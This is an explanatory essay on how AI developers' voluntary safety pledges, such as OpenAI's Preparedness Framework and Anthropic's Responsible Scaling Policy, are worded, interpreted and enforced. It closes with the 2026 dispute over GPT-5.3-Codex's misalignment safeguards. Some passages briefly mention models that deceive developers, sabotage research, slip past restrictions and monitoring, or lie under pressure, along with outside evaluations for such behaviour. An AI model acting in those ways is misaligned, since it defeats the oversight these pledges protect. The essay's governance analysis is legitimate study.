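# Interpreting and enforcing vaguely worded voluntary commitments by AI developers

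## What have AI developers promised?

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something that no law required at the time. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many of these, most of them about safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how it handles severe risks from its models. For a model at "Critical", the framework's top level of ability, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

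OpenAI's promise to halt further development applies only until it has *specified* adequate safeguards, which requires less than building and testing them. Elsewhere in the framework, however, OpenAI also commits to having safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. "Further development" might cover all work on the model, or only the training that would make it more capable. These ambiguities began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and now judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). Whether the delays amounted to a halt is still disputed.

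Under OpenAI's framework, people inside the company make the decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The framework gives regulators, customers and the public no vote and no stated right to insist that OpenAI comply.

There is the same uncertainty about what developers' promises to governments, published safety policies, charters and executives' public remarks mean, and how binding they are.

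### Promises to governments

On July 21, 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, went through the list. The companies undertook to:

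- attack their own models in search of dangerous uses, a practice called red teaming, with both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy;
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for instance by paying bounties;
- develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images;
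- publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Some of these commitments, such as having a bounty program, are much easier to check than others, such as "prioritizing" research. The commitments were also narrower than the headlines suggested. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The companies agreed to the commitments only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect.

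The commitments also had gaps. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" without describing how they would decide to release them. The companies also didn't explain how red-team results would affect a launch. Under the literal wording, a company could find something alarming in testing, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

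The next large set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came closer to the OpenAI clause. Sixteen companies signed them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and to define in it the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, a stronger promise than anything in the White House list. But each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others.

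In 2026 the Trump administration also turned to voluntary commitments. In June the president signed an executive order that, Newsday reported, lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework. This makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a company has kept its side.

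A more public agreement followed on September 29, 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, a test that depends a good deal on what the designers say they intended. The phrase "morally binding", which also appears in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* beside a comparison to a constitution, has no settled legal meaning. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the document in *The Joint Commitment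 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers published many more around the Paris summit of February 2025, when the Seoul promise fell due. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or revised frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

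The frameworks differ in detail but share a basic "if-then" rule. If a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes on. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is a good example, though OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The 2025 version covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI closely tracks three areas of ability and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that, once reached, is meant to trigger stated safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High ability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical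 ability could open unprecedented ones.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
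| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests before a launch. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The tests are supposed to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, along with the best available tools. For biological weapons, the questions cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent. Where the automated results need checking, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

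Staff then put the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes this decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including evidence about how good the tests were. This is sensible, because a test can be badly designed or out of date, but it also means that a high score does not by itself trigger anything.

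Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff have to list the plausible ways it could cause harm, whether through a malicious user or by acting on its own. They choose protections for each, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or restricting access, and decide how to measure whether the protections work. A second report covers all this and includes an estimate of the remaining risk. At High, the safeguards must be in place before deployment, along with suitable security during development. At Critical, the company also needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

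The last step is deciding whether to deploy. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Employees can report suspected violations through an internal channel. The company also promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

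Disagreement can arise at any of these steps from ambiguity, vagueness or reserved discretion. Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings, as "further development" does. Vague wording has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Most readers understand roughly what it is to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but nobody can say exactly when a risk has been sufficiently minimized. Reserved discretion leaves a decision to the company's judgment, as when OpenAI undertakes to bring in outside evaluators "if we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing. In an early complaint about vagueness, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

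### Charters and executives' statements

Some pledges are older than any safety framework. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Keeping the promise could require OpenAI to give up its whole competitive position, but whether the promise applies depends on OpenAI's opinion of a rival's values and of how close that rival has come.

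Executives' public statements are usually looser still. When the companies signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that they had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Listeners can compare that remark with the signed document. Often no such document exists, and the dispute is then partly about whether the speaker made a promise or only expressed a hope.

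### What "voluntary" means

A commitment is "voluntary" if no law compelled the company to make it, but making it may still have legal consequences. For example, no shop has to offer a lifetime guarantee on a saucepan, but one that advertises a guarantee and then refuses to honor it may well have a legal problem.

The White House commitments, announced in 2023, contained no terms on enforcement or compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that year that the companies may still have exposed themselves to action by the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, by making their promises in public. The agency has previously treated failure to keep certain public promises as an unfair or deceptive practice. Wildeford described a different route to liability, through negligence law. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies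 do. If most developers adopt a precaution, even voluntarily, a court may count its absence against a developer whose model causes harm.

A company can also usually take back a voluntary promise. After employees protested in 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it removed that commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford acknowledged that the change may have been justified, but noted that companies face few immediate consequences for withdrawing in this way. Competition makes withdrawal tempting, because a developer that spends less on safety can move faster than rivals that keep their promises.

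New statutes have also begun to cover some of the same subjects as developers' voluntary commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond what current law requires. A company's safety promises may therefore have quite different legal standing depending on which document contains them.

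Several groups might hold a developer to its word. Courts can award damages or order a company to act, if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Regulators can investigate and seek penalties. Investors can sue over misleading statements or sell their shares, and employees can object internally, report outside the company or resign. Customers can switch to another company. Journalists and independent researchers, some of whom score companies on how well they have kept their pledges, cannot compel a company to act, but the other groups often depend on them to learn that a company may have broken a promise.

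## Why are the pledges open to dispute, and who decides what they mean?

Before anyone can hold an AI developer to a pledge, they have to establish what it required. The wording is often vague, and the company that wrote the pledge usually also decides how to interpret it.

### Kinds of unclear wording

A pledge's wording can be ambiguous or vague, or it can leave a decision to the company. It can also have *open texture*, meaning that a term clear in ordinary cases may become uncertain in a case its author did not foresee.

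The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in his paper *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. The word "cat" is not especially vague in everyday use, but nobody has a rule for whether this creature is still a cat, because nobody has ever needed one. Waismann thought more exact definitions could remove vagueness but not open texture, since no definition anticipates every case.

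The best-known legal example is from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a town that bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart the same year, asked about a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the memorial broke the rule. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that people who write rules cannot know everything that will happen, or exactly what they would want if it did. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to choose between the child's fun and the peace of the park. In a legal system, that person is an official or a judge.

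These problems have different remedies. An author can fix an ambiguity by choosing one reading, and can usually reduce vagueness by adding a number or a test. Open texture will always leave some cases for somebody to decide later. If a company has reserved a decision for itself, making the rest of the sentence more precise does not help much. Many AI pledges have several of these problems at once.

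### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is ambiguous as well as vague. Read strictly, "minimize" means to make the risk as small as possible, so OpenAI must keep adding safeguards until no practical measure would reduce it further. On a looser reading, OpenAI only has to bring the risk down to a level that it finds acceptable. OpenAI's other wording supports the looser reading. Elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework, it uses "sufficiently reduce" and "sufficiently mitigated" for what seems to be the same duty. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, OpenAI promises to bring risks down "to acceptable levels".

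OpenAI's promise to sufficiently minimize risk is still vague, because outsiders don't know what level of risk it accepts. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the current version, promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. Staff must answer each plausible route to severe harm with at least one supporting claim. For a malicious user, they might claim that nobody can get the model to help, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. They also set a score that each safeguard has to reach, but the framework doesn't include these scores, and OpenAI presents its examples as illustrations, not a checklist. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, a promise to sufficiently minimize risk is compatible with any level of danger.

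What counts as sufficient protection can also change, even if the model and the text of the pledge stay the same. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a set of safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

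Even the meaning of "severe harm" depends on the document. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of casualties, while the Frontier Governance Framework's risks of severe harm include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a critic who applies one framework's definition to the other can get the wrong answer.

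OpenAI's Charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, and this promise is even harder to interpret. "Stop competing" might mean ending work on such a system while continuing to sell chatbots, or leaving the market altogether. "Close" is also vague. OpenAI's suggested two-year trigger depends on a probability of success, but the Charter gives no method for calculating it, and forecasters' estimates could easily differ several-fold.

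This clause also has open texture. It fits a case where one project is clearly ahead, but gives no guidance if three rivals are a few months apart. It also gives none if a rival's system can do nearly all office work but no physical work, since it is then hard to say whether the system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". And because OpenAI named no outside judge of a rival's values, the decision is left to OpenAI, which has the most to lose if it finds that the rival qualifies.

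### Anthropic's clauses

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, relies on the phrase "strong argument". For example, once AI systems can significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its products nor any theft of its model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

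Most of these passages are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. The phrase is part of a promise in narrower circumstances. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

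Someone alleging a breach would have to show that the argument was not strong, that the evidence about competitors was clear, and that Anthropic itself considered its lead significant. The last point concerns what the company believed more than what it did. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and writes that third parties overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of which arguments are adequate.

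"Highly capable" is a defined term, and parts of the definition are exact. A model qualifies "if we conclude" that it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

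Anthropic measures the acceleration against the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and against the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Progress has to be twice as fast as both. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of AI training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81, though a reader might assume 18. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration.

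Even with these calculations, the threshold left some cases unsettled. People discussing it asked whether it would be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed flat. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to make clear that this case would not count, because the threshold concerns the start of dramatic self-improvement. That may well be right, but the revision excludes a case that some readers would have included, and Anthropic has fewer duties when fewer models count as highly capable.

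Anthropic promises to share final, unredacted Risk Reports, its periodic accounts of the dangers of its models, with "a large number of Anthropic employees (at least 200)". "A large number" is vague, but the figure in parentheses removes most of the doubt. Someone could still quibble about whether a contractor is an employee or whether a link in a crowded inbox counts as sharing, but in nearly every real case a person with the distribution list could settle the matter in minutes. Only someone at Anthropic could do this, since outsiders don't have the list. Precise wording also isn't necessarily more demanding. The figure of 200 replaced an earlier promise to share the unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance.

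### Who interprets the pledges

Anthropic has a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The table shows who makes the main decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
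|---|---|---|
| What unclear wording means | The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls | The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model |
| Whether to go ahead with a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Whether to stop or reverse that decision | The board and the Trust must approve if the case depends heavily on comparison with the risks of rivals' models; otherwise the executives inform them | The board may reverse it where necessary |
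| Whether to change the text | The chief executive and the officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides |

Anthropic's officer can propose the wording of the company's pledges, interpret them, approve decisions under them and receive reports that the company has broken them, which is an unusual combination of roles for one person. As safeguards, staff can report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and the recipients of any report about the officer must include a board member.

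OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say on coverage, but its independence is limited. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and chooses its chair. OpenAI also specifies that leadership can act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicted that the company would do what its leaders wanted, and that neither the group nor the board would successfully object.

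That prediction may be too pessimistic about the board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The framework contains no such instruction for an executive who interprets it in the middle of a product launch.

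The people who prepare the evidence also influence how a company applies its thresholds. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders for each area of risk all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

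Other developers also interpret their own commitments in-house. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind assigned review of its response plans to internal governance councils. Meta, in its framework from the same month, left the final risk assessment to senior decision-makers, with advice from internal and sometimes external experts. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks. Of the three companies, xAI relied most on numbers, but it chose the tests that produced them.

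### The problem with interpreting one's own rules

When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own pledges in 2026, OpenAI was also the authorized interpreter of those pledges. American lawyers have argued for decades about a similar arrangement in government, where federal agencies write regulations and then must interpret them when a dispute arises. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a case about overtime pay for police officers in St. Louis, the Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's interpretation of its own regulation. Under the principle the Court applied, which dates from 1945, an agency's reading prevails unless it is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

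The legal scholar John Manning had criticized that principle a year earlier in the *Columbia Law Review*. Writing a clear regulation takes work, attracts objections from people who can see what is coming, and restricts the agency later. If courts will accept whatever meaning the agency eventually gives a vague regulation, the agency can avoid most of these problems by writing vaguely and filling in the details once it knows what result it wants. The public then loses fair warning and the chance to comment on what the regulation will actually require. A legislature has more reason to avoid vagueness, because somebody else will interpret its statutes. Manning wanted courts to give an agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

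The Supreme Court reconsidered the principle in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which a Vietnam veteran seeking backdated disability benefits disputed what the Department of Veterans Affairs meant by "relevant" records. The Court kept the principle but narrowed it. Judges must first try all the usual methods of interpretation and find that the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect fair and considered judgment. The last requirement rules out readings that the agency produced for the lawsuit or that take people by surprise.

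Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, doubted that agencies write vaguely on purpose. She saw hardly any evidence of it and thought they had stronger reasons to write clearly. Agencies want people to comply, which is easier when the rules are clear, and businesses press them for precision. A court may also interpret a vague rule against the agency, or a new administration with different views may interpret it its own way. In a statistical study of federal rules published the same year, Daniel Walters found no sign that the principle had made agencies write more vaguely.

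Manning's worry about incentives seems to apply with more force to AI companies, because most of Kagan's opposing pressures are weaker. A business that must obey a regulation has good reason to demand clarity from the agency, but an AI developer is writing rules for itself. It doesn't have to publish a draft and answer comments, and no court routinely reviews how it interprets them. Private law doesn't generally favor the author either, since courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it.

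Still, an incentive to be vague doesn't prove that a company wrote any particular clause vaguely on purpose. A company that interprets its own rules may also interpret them strictly. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It also rated its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which brought extra obligations.

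The conditions in *Kisor* help outsiders judge how far to trust a developer's reading of its own pledges. An interpretation deserves more weight if the company published it as its official position, with technical reasons, before it had a launch at stake. It deserves much less if it first appears in a spokesperson's reply to an accusation.

### Rules and standards

Developers also have good reasons to avoid detailed wording. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives. A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because officials decide much of what it requires when they apply it to a particular driver. Rules take more effort to write, since someone has to work out the right limit in advance, but standards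 take more effort to use, since drivers have to guess what they require and courts have to decide each case. Rules are therefore better for behavior that is common and much the same each time, and standards for behavior that is rare or varied.

On this analysis, standards suit much of frontier AI safety. A handful of companies release a few major models a year, and each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. A detailed rule might therefore apply only once or twice before becoming obsolete.

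Anthropic gives similar reasons from experience. Its early policy contained specific testing requirements, such as using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and leaving a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 it replaced these with more general requirements, because research could make specific methods outdated and the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. It had also found that testing every three months led staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or raise an alarm long before there was any real danger. By 2026 Anthropic considered a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the sort of argument a developer should make and the kinds of attacker that argument should address.

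A poorly chosen number can be worse than a vague word. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to keep its model's rate of dishonesty below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders could check that promise fairly easily, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed.

In arguing for standards, however, Kaplow assumes that someone other than the driver decides whether the speed was excessive. The fast pace of AI research justifies settling some questions later, but not letting the developer settle them alone. Anthropic's own preference for third-party judges supports the same conclusion.

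The argument for flexibility is also weaker for tasks that recur on a schedule, and Anthropic uses rules for these. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, updates its board quarterly on reports of noncompliance, and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. As a result, the precise promises in its policy are mostly about procedure, while those about how safe a model has to be are mostly standards.

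### Outside reviewers

Outside review could supply the independent judge that standards need. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could report that only 150 employees received a document that should have gone to 200, but would not assess whether the document made a strong argument for safety. The review therefore concentrates on the clauses that were already the easiest to interpret.

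Anthropic has a separate process for reviewing the substance of Risk Reports. An outside reviewer reads a nearly unredacted report, then publishes an assessment that covers its reasoning, states any disagreements with its main claims, and says whether the public version's redactions were reasonable. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve their selection. Apart from confidentiality obligations, they may publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

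This is much closer to independent interpretation, but it has two important limits. First, review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", or if the Trust asks for it. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The test for redaction refers to what a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust apply it. Second, a reviewer's disagreement does not stop a deployment. Anthropic hopes that the public and its employees will take reviewers' opinions seriously, and calls the practice an experiment.

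In its original framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored that promise. The same critique called the 2025 version, which leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, weaker but more honest. OpenAI has described the results of external testing as "additional evidence alongside our own assessments", to inform decisions that remain with the company.

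In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-level" access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. That phrase is also vague, because a safety researcher and an accountant at the same company can have access to very different things. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disagreements.

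OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had published the terms of its assessment three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It agreed to spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

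The agreement includes a process for disputes about access, redactions and other conditions. Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The process has no arbitrator from outside OpenAI and its parent.

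The publication rules are fairly restrictive. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the models the public knows least about. It can, however, disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

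Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which do not allow OpenAI to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

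Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety program fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought it plausibly satisfied the commitments OpenAI had made at the White House but not Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He still welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary agreement to the work.

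These assessments can do more to inform outsiders than to change who decides what the pledges mean. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests miss an important kind of deception, but its published terms give it no power to rule that OpenAI has failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can review leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is also rewriting that framework, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that outside organizations would take part. Those organizations may be able to influence the wording before the next dispute over its meaning.

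## What happened when critics said OpenAI had crossed its own lines?

Critics twice accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework in 2026, and both disputes depended on how to read its cybersecurity entries. The first, in February, was about which safeguards a model rated High needs. The second, which began in July, was about which models count as Critical and what OpenAI has to do once it has one.

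### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model is High in this area if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains the rating. Staff used three sets of tests: professional hacking puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's threshold on all three. OpenAI considered reaching it on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and applied the rating as a precaution.

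A table in OpenAI's framework lists each capability threshold, the risk associated with it and the safeguards that follow from reaching it. For the High threshold in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

The risk column describes two dangers. One is that outsiders could launch far more attacks by automating them. The other is that a model could get past OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring, and the description of this danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing it.

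The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, relied on the safeguards column. It argued that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, and said the company did not appear to have them. OpenAI read the two columns together. It said the safeguards address the danger described beside them, which arises only if a model also has long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

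OpenAI had already published this interpretation in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needs the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group later filed the episode under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

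### Which reading the text favors

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which ties each safeguard to a risk. The framework's test for safeguards is also whether they sufficiently minimize the "associated" risk. And it would be odd to require protection against a danger that a model cannot pose.

On balance, though, the text better supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column already includes conditions, applying protections against misuse to external deployment and protections against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted long-range autonomy to be another condition, that column was the obvious place to put it.

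Elsewhere, the framework lets staff writing a Safeguards Report argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm because of its "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement and doesn't exempt a model from it. If so, staff who rely on a lack of autonomy must still write a Safeguards Report, which has to include evidence, limitations and an estimate of the remaining risk.

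Long-range autonomy also has its own entry in a second table, which covers abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track as closely. Under that entry, OpenAI is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Read literally, this covers every High model, autonomous or not, though the more natural reading limits it to High models that also have long-range autonomy. On that reading, OpenAI's interpretation would leave the cybersecurity entry with little to add, since the separate entry would already require a report whenever both abilities were present. The overlap is incomplete, because a report is not the same as a safeguard and the second table's heading is only "Potential response", but neither reading of the entry gives OpenAI's interpretation much support.

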